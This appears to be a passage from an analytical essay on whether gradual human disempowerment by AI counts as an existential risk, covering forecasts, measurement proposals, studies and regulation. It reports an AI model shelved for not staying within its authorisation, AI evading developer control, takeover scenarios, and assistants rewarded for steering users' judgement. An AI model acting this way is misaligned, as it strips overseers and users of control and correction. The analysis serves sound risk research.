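AI would be a harder case because of what economists call a commitment problem. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over disputed land, so they divide the land 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The stronger country may later come back for the rest, with more land to support its army. In the same way, a country that agreed to use less AI would give up strength it would need if the others cheated.

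Assadi discusses several ways to make promises more reliable. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement. More speculatively, they could jointly build "treaty bots" to enforce the agreement on both sides, but each country would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the machines. In a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament, entrants wrote inspection software that looked sound but hid a deliberate flaw. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

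Davidson sees a related problem with using AI to check AI. One country's AI might have to inspect all the training data and code behind the other country's AI to establish that it was trustworthy. The other country would refuse, because it could not yet trust the AI doing the inspection.

A strong defensive advantage would remove the need for trust. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there could keep their way of life because no farmers could take their land. A well-defended country could keep humans in its ministries and accept being poorer than its neighbours. But it is unclear whether future weapons will favour defence, and a country that depended on imported AI or chips might not be safe even with strong defences.

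Assadi combines the conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented values of 80, 60 and 70 percent, the minimum is about 34 percent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. The calculation assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, and that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to rogue AI first.

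The result would also differ from the probability of an existential catastrophe, since an evolutionary future could turn out well. Competition produced much of today's world, including many things people value. But Assadi sees no reason to expect that whatever wins will also be best.

He describes two ways competition could have lasting effects. If technology eventually stopped advancing, the practices winning at that point might keep winning indefinitely. Competition could also change what people or their AI successors want, so even if someone later ended it, the people or AIs deciding what came next would already have different values. People could regain control and still choose a future their ancestors would have considered a disaster.

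### Whether AI companies held back in 2026

AI companies faced a version of this problem in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect this, because a company in a close race has much more to lose by pausing than one with a large lead.

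OpenAI nevertheless stopped several times. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

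These decisions are good evidence that a company can hold back for a while during a race, but weaker evidence that companies can coordinate, because its rivals carried on. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, eight days later.

The companies also made promises to one another. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Employees addressed the subject in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but it cannot bind their employers.

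On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. It is too early to know whether either step will change what the companies do.

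The fishers of Alanya could see one another's boats and punish anyone who took the wrong spot. Outside evaluators and auditors might let AI companies see more of what their rivals are doing, which would make an agreement easier to keep. But the accord lacks a penalty that would make cheating unprofitable.

The pauses also concerned a different danger. OpenAI stopped because its systems had gone beyond their limits. This was visible and embarrassing, and it could have harmed the company directly. Firms that replace their staff with obedient AI have no comparable reason to stop. None of these promises limits how many jobs or decisions customers hand over to AI, so Hammer Co.'s owner was under as much pressure to buy the robots after the accord as before it.

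## Estimating how likely it is

The pressure on Hammer Co.'s owner is a good reason to expect that AI will spread. Much more would have to happen before humanity lost its future this way, and the probability is easier to judge in five parts:

1. AI becomes able to replace most human work.
2. Firms, governments and households adopt it widely.
3. People everywhere lose influence as a result.
4. The loss destroys a large fraction of what humanity's future could have been worth.
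5. The loss is permanent.

The probability of each part assumes that the earlier parts have come true, so multiplying the five together gives the probability of the whole. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary people.

| Part | Calmer person | More worried person |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to replace most work | 80% | 90% |
| Wide adoption | 90% | 95% |
| Loss of influence | 55% | 80% |
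| Great severity | 20% | 50% |
| Permanence | 25% | 60% |
| All five together | about 2% | about 21% |

The two people nearly agree that AI will become capable and spread. But one person's total is about ten times the other's, mainly because they disagree about how severe and permanent the loss would be. More evidence about AI might not settle their disagreement, since the severity of the loss depends partly on how much self-government matters.

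Judging each part on its own can easily make the total misleadingly low. The probability of permanence, for example, has to be estimated for a world in which people have already lost their influence. Strikes and revolts may no longer work in that world, so the fact that most dictatorships have eventually fallen may not justify a low probability.

The four test cases depend on different parts of the chain. Some firms will almost certainly lose to competitors that use AI, and a state could fall behind long before AI can do most work, so neither event is much evidence about the later parts. The case of the prosperous but powerless population requires a worldwide loss of influence. The case of the population priced out of necessities also requires property and public support to fail, so it is less likely, but the loss would more clearly be severe.

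Forecasters have paid most attention to what AI will be able to do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047. To count as AGI in the survey, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could replace most office workers well before meeting that standard, though it might still need people for physical work.

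The later parts have had much less attention. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits "p(doom)", a nickname for the probability that AI destroys humanity, into four component probabilities. Two experts could give the same total for different reasons, but the paper notes that nobody seemed to have asked experts to estimate the components.

### What the published figures cover

In 2024, Critch gave an unusually high and specific estimate, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He saw a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He saw another 35 percent chance that people will lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out that way. Critch has confirmed that the two figures don't overlap, so they imply a 65 percent chance that humanity survives the first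 AGI systems and, if it does, about a 77 percent chance that the gradual process still kills everyone.

Critch's figure covers only extinction, so it leaves out futures in which people are prosperous but powerless. It also includes some futures that are not entirely accidental. He expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to knowingly tolerate an economy that was replacing humanity, and to gain power by doing so. He had met AI developers who told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive. If people like that drove the process, it would not be purely gradual disempowerment, because some people would intend or at least welcome the outcome.

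Critch gave dates, so people can check his forecast later. He put an 80 percent chance on AGI arriving before the end of 2029. He placed most of the gradual danger between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. Nothing that had happened by October 2026 could confirm or refute the 50 percent estimate. An early sign would be a decline in industries that serve only people, such as health care and farming, while industries that machines also need, such as mining and construction, kept growing.

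He does not appear to have published a revised figure. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, but presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

Davidson's guess is far lower. He accepts that every human could lose power even if developers had solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives only a ratio, so the probability depends on how likely those two dangers are. If someone puts each at 10 percent, his guess implies about 1 percent, or about 2 percent if he meant the two combined. He made the guess in rough notes after a couple of days of reading and thinking about the 2025 paper.

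The comparison also leaves out futures in which most people lose their influence but a few owners and rulers keep theirs, because Davidson counts those as power concentration. It excludes futures in which slightly misaligned AI makes competition more harmful, although he considers that version more distinctive and worth some thought.

Even allowing for these differences, Critch and Davidson disagree a great deal. Critch put the gradual route at 50 percent and an early loss of control at 35 percent. Davidson thought his version of the gradual route was about a tenth as likely as the better-known dangers. Much of the disagreement is about how powerful people will respond. Davidson expects them to protect themselves once truthful AI advisers warn them, while Critch expects enough of them to accept the outcome.

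Surveys usually ask about a broader outcome than gradual disempowerment. In 2023, a large survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A researcher who answered 5 percent might have been thinking only of a sudden takeover, or only of a slow loss of influence. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether comfortable people without power are "severely" disempowered.

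The answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Both groups had chosen to spend time on the subject, so they may already have been more worried than other people.

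*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models, when asked the same question as the researchers, gave a median answer of 10 percent. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. This is weak evidence, because the models learned from much of the same text and may be repeating what people have written about the question.

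People who work on gradual disempowerment also tend to combine it with other dangers. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes one of them as saying that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not". That estimate covers both a sudden event involving rogue AI and a gradual process.

Other forecasts use a clearer threshold but measure deaths instead of lost influence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10 percent if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and 2 percent if it advances slowly. The prosperous but powerless population would not meet this threshold, because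 nobody has to die. Even the population priced out of necessities might not meet it if it shrank slowly over a century.

The same experts gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is closer to a forecast about influence, but an authoritarian government can still have a human ruler, so the estimate is more relevant to power concentration than to gradual disempowerment.

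*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. But an outcome can be catastrophic without destroying humanity's future.

80,000 Hours gives no figure and says it is very uncertain. It finds the scenarios hard to separate from the danger of power-seeking AI and from questions about whether digital minds matter morally. Declining to give a figure seems the most defensible position, since no published estimate covers all forms of gradual disempowerment and nothing else. A careful person could put the chance that gradual disempowerment is itself an existential catastrophe well below 1 percent or above 10 percent, depending mostly on how severe and permanent they expect it to be.

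### When most of the danger is indirect

Gradual disempowerment could also be an existential risk factor, meaning that it makes other existential catastrophes more likely. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives the example of war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity but could lead countries to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that people gradually lose most of their influence. In 5 percent of those cases, the loss is itself an existential catastrophe. Losing influence also raises the chance of an AI takeover from 5 to 15 percent, and we assume that any takeover would be an existential catastrophe. These figures are invented.

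| Route | Calculation | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment is itself the catastrophe | 40% × 5% | 2 percentage points |
| Disempowerment makes takeover more likely | 40% × (15% − 5%) | 4 percentage points |

Two-thirds of the added danger comes through takeover. The two rows overlap slightly, because AI could seize control after people had already lost it permanently. If the two events are independent, removing the overlap reduces the total from 6 points to 5.7.

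A takeover might become more likely because AI would already run the banks, power grids and armies. An AI system attempting one would have less left to seize, and fewer people would know how to stop it.

This matters even to someone who thinks the prosperous but powerless population has lost nothing of value. That person would drop the 2 points from the example but keep the 4 points, because comfortable people could still lose everything in a later takeover.

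The estimate for takeover has to isolate the effect of disempowerment, which is difficult because very capable AI could cause both disempowerment and takeover. Suppose the chance of takeover would be 12 percent in a world with equally capable AI where people had kept their jobs and their say in government. Disempowerment would then add 3 percentage points in the cases where it happens, or 1.2 points overall, which is less than the 2 points from the direct danger.

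The balance also changes if disempowerment is more often a catastrophe in itself. If that were true in 10 percent of cases instead of 5, the two routes in the original example would add 4 percentage points each. So the example shows only that the indirect danger could be larger than the direct one.

### Measuring who decides

Many statistics about AI measure what it can do or how many people use it, but not who makes the decisions. Hammer Co.'s owner could run the whole factory with robots and still choose every price and supplier, while another owner might use a single AI program but always follow its advice.

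In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure influence directly, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is "decisive" if its members can settle a question by agreeing among themselves, and "minimal" if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

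Imagine a pension board that decides by majority vote. The table shows what happens as AI systems join it.

| Members of the board | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Only people | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 people and 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 people and 3 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

When two AI systems join, the people can still win on their own if at least four of the five agree. Once three AI systems have replaced three people, the AI systems can decide everything without the remaining two. Moon and Boudreaux call adding AI members "AI enfranchisement" and removing people "human disenfranchisement".

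They also describe "agenda control", in which AI shapes the options that people see. If all five people keep their seats but an AI system selects the two proposals they vote on, the figures would match those in the first row, even though the board might never hear about the proposal it would have liked best. A useful measurement therefore has to include the stage at which someone draws up the options.

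In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides every question. That could also describe rule by a human dictator, so we would still need to know who was in the coalition.

The model is directly relevant to gradual disempowerment because it concerns influence, and it could in principle apply to a firm, a parliament or an international body. But it doesn't measure how much influence people have lost so far, and Moon and Boudreaux note that there are no widely accepted metrics for this. It would also be hard to list the decisive coalitions in a whole economy, where nobody votes on prices and millions of separate purchases help set them.

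In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each system handles. His team is also developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

These signs can be hard to interpret. If pension officials used to override 20 percent of an AI system's decisions and now override 1 percent, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. An auditor could find out by planting obvious mistakes and counting how many the officials catch.

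### Influence in individual conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for a more personal loss of influence by using AI to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

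The study counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, some users repeatedly asked Claude to write messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude.

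Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, it seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kinds of people who gave ratings may have changed.

These results are weak evidence about whether humanity is losing control of its future. The researchers describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured. Every member of the prosperous but powerless population might think clearly and act on their own values at home, yet have no effect on the government. The researchers also don't count a lost skill as disempowering if people can still understand the world and act on their values without it, as when drivers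 with GPS forget how to navigate by the stars. Lost skills could matter more for humanity as a whole, because people might need them to take work back from AI.

A more relevant finding is that users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations. If companies train assistants to win approval, they may encourage more of these conversations, and a company whose assistant protected users' judgement might lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure in culture. The study covers only one company's product, so it doesn't show that this has happened across the market.

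### Adoption, jobs and delegation

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. The figures appear in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). They are evidence that adoption is spreading from a fairly low level. They don't measure whether people are losing influence, because a firm that uses AI to edit emails counts the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers.

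Employment figures are a little more informative, because workers have bargaining power only while employers need them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. If this gap spread to older workers and other occupations, workers as a whole would have less bargaining power. So far, as the title indicates, displacement is not widespread. Young people who cannot enter one occupation may also find work in another, and they still have political influence through voting.

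Anthropic's measure comes closest to showing who makes the decisions. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. This suggests that an organisation can hand over a large part of its skilled work within months.

However, Claude does this work under human supervision, and the percentage doesn't measure how often supervisors reject its choices. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Its staff build AI and have early access to it, so a pension office would probably adopt it more slowly. The figure is stronger evidence that AI will become able to replace most work than it is that people everywhere will lose influence.

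### What nobody yet measures

Kulveit and colleagues proposed indicators for the economy, culture and the state. Researchers have measured parts of some, but several appear to have no regularly published figures.

| Proposed indicator | Nearest existing measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income | Labour's share of national income | A separate category for AI, whose earnings mostly count as capital income |
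| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | Surveys of AI use, and Anthropic's figure for its own research | A count of decisions across many companies |
| Money that AI spends without supervision | None apparent | Any regular figure |
| How common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | Studies of single products, such as the one by Sharma and colleagues | Comparable figures across companies and over several years |
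| AI's role in lawmaking, courts and security forces | None apparent | Any regular figure across countries |
| How much votes and other democratic processes change policy | Indices that rate countries' democratic institutions | A way to tell whether officials still respond to citizens |

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. A government could require large companies to report how much money their AI systems spend without a person's approval, much as it already requires them to publish accounts. Data on security forces would be harder to get, because governments keep much of it secret.

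Even complete figures wouldn't show how much influence people can lose before the loss becomes critical, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question. AI might make half of all major corporate decisions while people could still reverse every one, or only a tenth of them but in areas where nobody could reverse them.

The effect of votes and protests may be the hardest thing to measure. A comfortable population might ask little of its government and get everything it asks for. Nobody would learn whether citizens still had any influence until they demanded something that the government did not want to give or that its AI systems advised against.

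## Deciding whether to use the label

Someone could accept every step in the argument for gradual disempowerment and still prefer not to call it an existential risk. The term affects which projects people fund and what they imagine when they hear a warning, and many people misunderstand it. Ord, for example, estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) points out that the media repeatedly present this as the chance of extinction, although the estimate also covers futures in which people survive. If "existential catastrophe" includes the prosperous but powerless population, many listeners will take a warning about it to mean that everyone is going to die.

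### The case for a narrow term

Existential risk is a useful category for funders partly because it covers few problems. Suppose a foundation divides its existential risk budget among engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI takeover. If it adds gradual disempowerment, people who work on factory closures, addictive apps and the decline of local newspapers may soon ask for funding too, because each of these could be one step in a slow loss of human influence. The foundation would then need some other way to decide what matters most.

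The label is especially easy to misapply to ordinary job loss. If AI replaces the workers at Hammer Co., that looks just like the early part of the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But earlier waves of automation also eliminated jobs without destroying humanity's future.

Claims about a slow process can also be hard to refute, unlike a prediction that an asteroid will hit the Earth on 1 May. The claim that humanity is gradually losing control, for example, fits with falling wages but also with rising wages, because wages may rise before they collapse. The remedy is to state in advance what would count against the claim. For instance, someone could predict that by 2035 pension officials will be unable to overrule their AI systems, and an auditor could then test whether they can.

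Disagreement about values is harder to deal with because no expert can tell a government how much self-government is worth, the way a physicist can tell it whether an asteroid would kill everyone.

A frightening label may also encourage extreme remedies. Cremer and Kemp call the danger that an attempt to protect humanity will harm it "response risk". They mention Bostrom's argument that preventing some catastrophes would require extreme surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian state could take over. Such measures would be an especially bad way to protect people from losing influence over their governments.

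A foundation could avoid the first two problems by asking applicants to show that a loss would reach people everywhere and be very hard to reverse. Most factory closures would fail that test. The disagreement about values would remain, so anyone who uses the label for the prosperous but powerless population should say how much their conclusion depends on their values.

### The case for including slow processes

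Bostrom's original list of existential risks already included gradual "whimpers", so insisting on a sudden event narrows the term, and it isn't quite right to call the inclusion of gradual disempowerment a "widening". But many people do picture a sudden event, which can distort their estimates of the danger.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, found an example in work by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and they describe four "survival stories": technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough, people ban dangerous AI, the AI turns out to have harmless goals, or safety measures work perfectly. In their model, any one of these would save humanity.

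Vredenburgh objects that the model leaves out slow dangers, which Kasirzadeh calls accumulative. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, firms and ministries could still install more of the existing AI, and society could become more fragile each year. A limit on AI's abilities would then rule out a takeover by a future superintelligence, but it wouldn't make humanity safe.

The omission could make a large difference. Suppose each survival story has a 50 percent chance of coming true if the ones before it have failed. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the probability that it does is about 6 percent. Now suppose that when AI reaches a technical limit, which happens half the time, a slow process still has a 10 percent chance of ruining humanity's future. That adds 5 percentage points, for a total of about 11 percent. In this invented example, the original model leaves out almost half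 of the danger.

Vredenburgh would also count more outcomes as existential than the three philosophers do. They include extinction, partial extinction and serious threats to people's autonomy, but not very low wellbeing. Vredenburgh thinks it could be on a par with extinction if AI systems competed with people for resources until the average human life was unacceptably bad. The population priced out of necessities fits that description even if nobody starves. The prosperous but powerless population does not, though its loss of control might count as a loss of autonomy.

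When a danger builds slowly, governments may not see the early, serious accident that some people hope will persuade them to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh explains why with the example of banks. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no single failure was alarming enough to bring stricter rules. By the time a shock spread through the whole system, the reserves were already too low.

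After the financial crisis, central banks relied more on stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. A government could similarly test whether its pension office could pay everyone for a month without AI. This would be useful, but it would not detect every kind of disempowerment. For example, the office might pass each year while voters lost all influence over how much it paid.

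Caution can also fail if officials examine one decision at a time. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, a decision-maker should not choose a policy with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, argues that what the principle rules out depends on how many choices the decision-maker considers together. For example, a regulator might block anything with more than a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If a thousand organisations each ask to hand a task to AI, and each request adds a 0.01 percent chance, the regulator will approve them all, even though the combined chance is almost 10 percent.

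If the regulator had judged the thousand requests as a group, the same rule would have blocked them. But the principle doesn't specify which group to use, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose a broad one, given how they have handled climate change.

### Who gets to define it

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the usual definitions of existential risk reflect the values of a small and unusual group, whose outlook they call the "techno-utopian approach". People who hold it tend to believe that technology could give our descendants far better minds and bodies, that a world with more happy lives is better, and that the distant future should often outweigh the present. Bostrom's definition of existential risk grew out of this approach. Cremer and Kemp point out that under his definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life would count as an existential catastrophe if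 technology never advanced much, which many people would find very strange.

The evidence that these values are unusual is decent but incomplete. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. Researchers have surveyed the general public much less about its hopes for the distant future. The specialists are mostly based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund much of their work.

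Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the science from the ethics. Some researchers would study what could cause extinction or a global catastrophe. A much wider group would need to consider which kinds of society are acceptable, ideally through public deliberation. An easier first step would be to list the dystopias that almost nobody wants. The scenario in which people are priced out of necessities would surely be on the list, but many people might not add the one in which they are prosperous but powerless.

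They also think "Is this an existential risk?" is a naive question. They would ask how much a process raises the overall chance of human extinction, and by what plausible routes. Their question works better for an outcompeted state with nuclear weapons, because answering it means considering the war that state might start. It works badly for the prosperous but powerless population, because if losing control does not make extinction more likely, the answer is zero however much those people have lost.

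Under Cremer and Kemp's proposal, the public would have to decide how bad that loss is. This seems fair, but the decision cannot wait indefinitely, because people can make it democratically only while they still have political influence. Cremer and Kemp see a related problem in Ord's plan to make humanity safe first and then reflect at length on its potential. They object that nobody can identify every threat to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential includes.

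### Do existential warnings distract people?

Critics also worry that talk of existential risk distracts from harm AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in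 tone.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The closest thing to a distraction effect was in the second experiment, where readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop was not quite statistically significant after adjustment, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

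This is fairly good evidence against a simple version of the worry, in which a frightened reader stops caring about biased algorithms. But the participants read only a few headlines, and the researchers didn't track their views over the following months. The study also measured only opinions, and a foundation could move its grants from present harms to existential risk even if the public remained equally worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

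Hoes and Gilardi compared existential risks with immediate ones, and participants' answers suggested that people see these as distinct. Their study wasn't designed to test the effect of calling gradual disempowerment existential. Gradual disempowerment belongs partly to both groups, because it could begin with job losses and end with a permanent loss of control. A warning about it might make people take job losses more seriously, or make a familiar problem sound like science fiction.

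People who want to persuade the public may do better without the label. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for the view that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaigner might therefore persuade more people by describing an official who can no longer correct a mistake in a pension than by talking about humanity's potential. How well the label persuades people has no bearing on whether it is accurate.

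### What existing rules would notice

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have each defined severe AI risk. A useful test of these definitions is whether they cover harm without an incident or a culprit. Suppose AI-run businesses buy up farmland over twenty years, food prices rise, and millions of people go hungry. Every purchase is legal, and every AI system does what its owner asks.

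California's SB 53 would not cover this. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which an advanced AI model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
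- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The famine would cause far more than 50 deaths, but not in a single incident, and buying land is not a crime. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not cover a federal agency that legally replaced its officials with AI. California's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions each year, but "catastrophic risk" is not among them.

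New York's rules are now almost the same. The original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from particular kinds of AI conduct. In March 2026, New York dropped the ban and replaced "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

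New York leaves a little more room for change. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will publish a yearly report from 2028 and can recommend updates to the act. The office could propose a definition that covers slow harm, but it is not required to.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that these include risks to society's wellbeing, such as harm to democratic processes. A company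 could use this part of the code to report that its model was helping governments ignore their voters.

But each company assesses its own models, and gradual disempowerment comes from many organisations adopting many models. Every developer could truthfully report that its own product made little difference, just as each of the thousand requests to the cautious regulator added little risk. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a commentary on the code's first draft, gave a related warning that better-evidenced risks might receive too few resources, or that companies might address them only in the model and ignore the context in which people use it.

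The AI laboratories' frameworks have similar limits. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so its single-incident definition of those risks sets the legal minimum. Companies can cover more, but their categories mostly concern what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Laboratories can test for such abilities before they release a model, but they have no comparable test for how voters' influence will change if every ministry adopts it.

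| Rules | What they cover | Would they cover the slow famine? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident | No |
| New York's original RAISE Act | Deaths, injuries or damage from particular kinds of AI conduct | Probably not |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | The same as California's law | No, but officials can recommend changes |
| EU Code of Practice | Four specified risks, plus other risks to health, safety, rights and society | Possibly, if a company identifies it as a risk from its own model |
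| Laboratories' frameworks | Mostly dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons | Probably not |

This gap is partly deliberate, and a narrow definition has advantages. A developer can find out whether its model helps people build weapons, but it can't control how many farms other companies buy. Tax, labour and competition law may be better tools for slow harm. However, a government that relies on AI safety law for warning of gradual disempowerment will probably get none. Calling the process existential wouldn't fix this, because these laws' definitions don't depend on that word. Lawmakers would have to add a duty to measure slow changes or amend the requirement for a single incident.

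### Other labels

Regulators and funders could use several other terms, and each would lead them to do something different.

"Systemic risk" has two common meanings. Cremer and Kemp use it for the danger that one disruption will spread into wider failures, as in a banking crisis. Under the EU's AI Act, it means roughly a large-scale risk to health, safety or society from the most capable AI models. A "societal-scale risk" is one large enough to affect a whole society. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads used the term for pandemics and nuclear war when they called for action to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

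*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the term "existential risk factor" to existing AI, and argues that its social and political harms could make other existential risks worse. This gives people who study present harms a reason to work with people who study distant ones. The paper also calls for estimates of how likely each route to greater risk is. Without them, a funder can't tell how much a given factor matters.

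| Label | What a regulator might do | What a funder might support | What they might miss |
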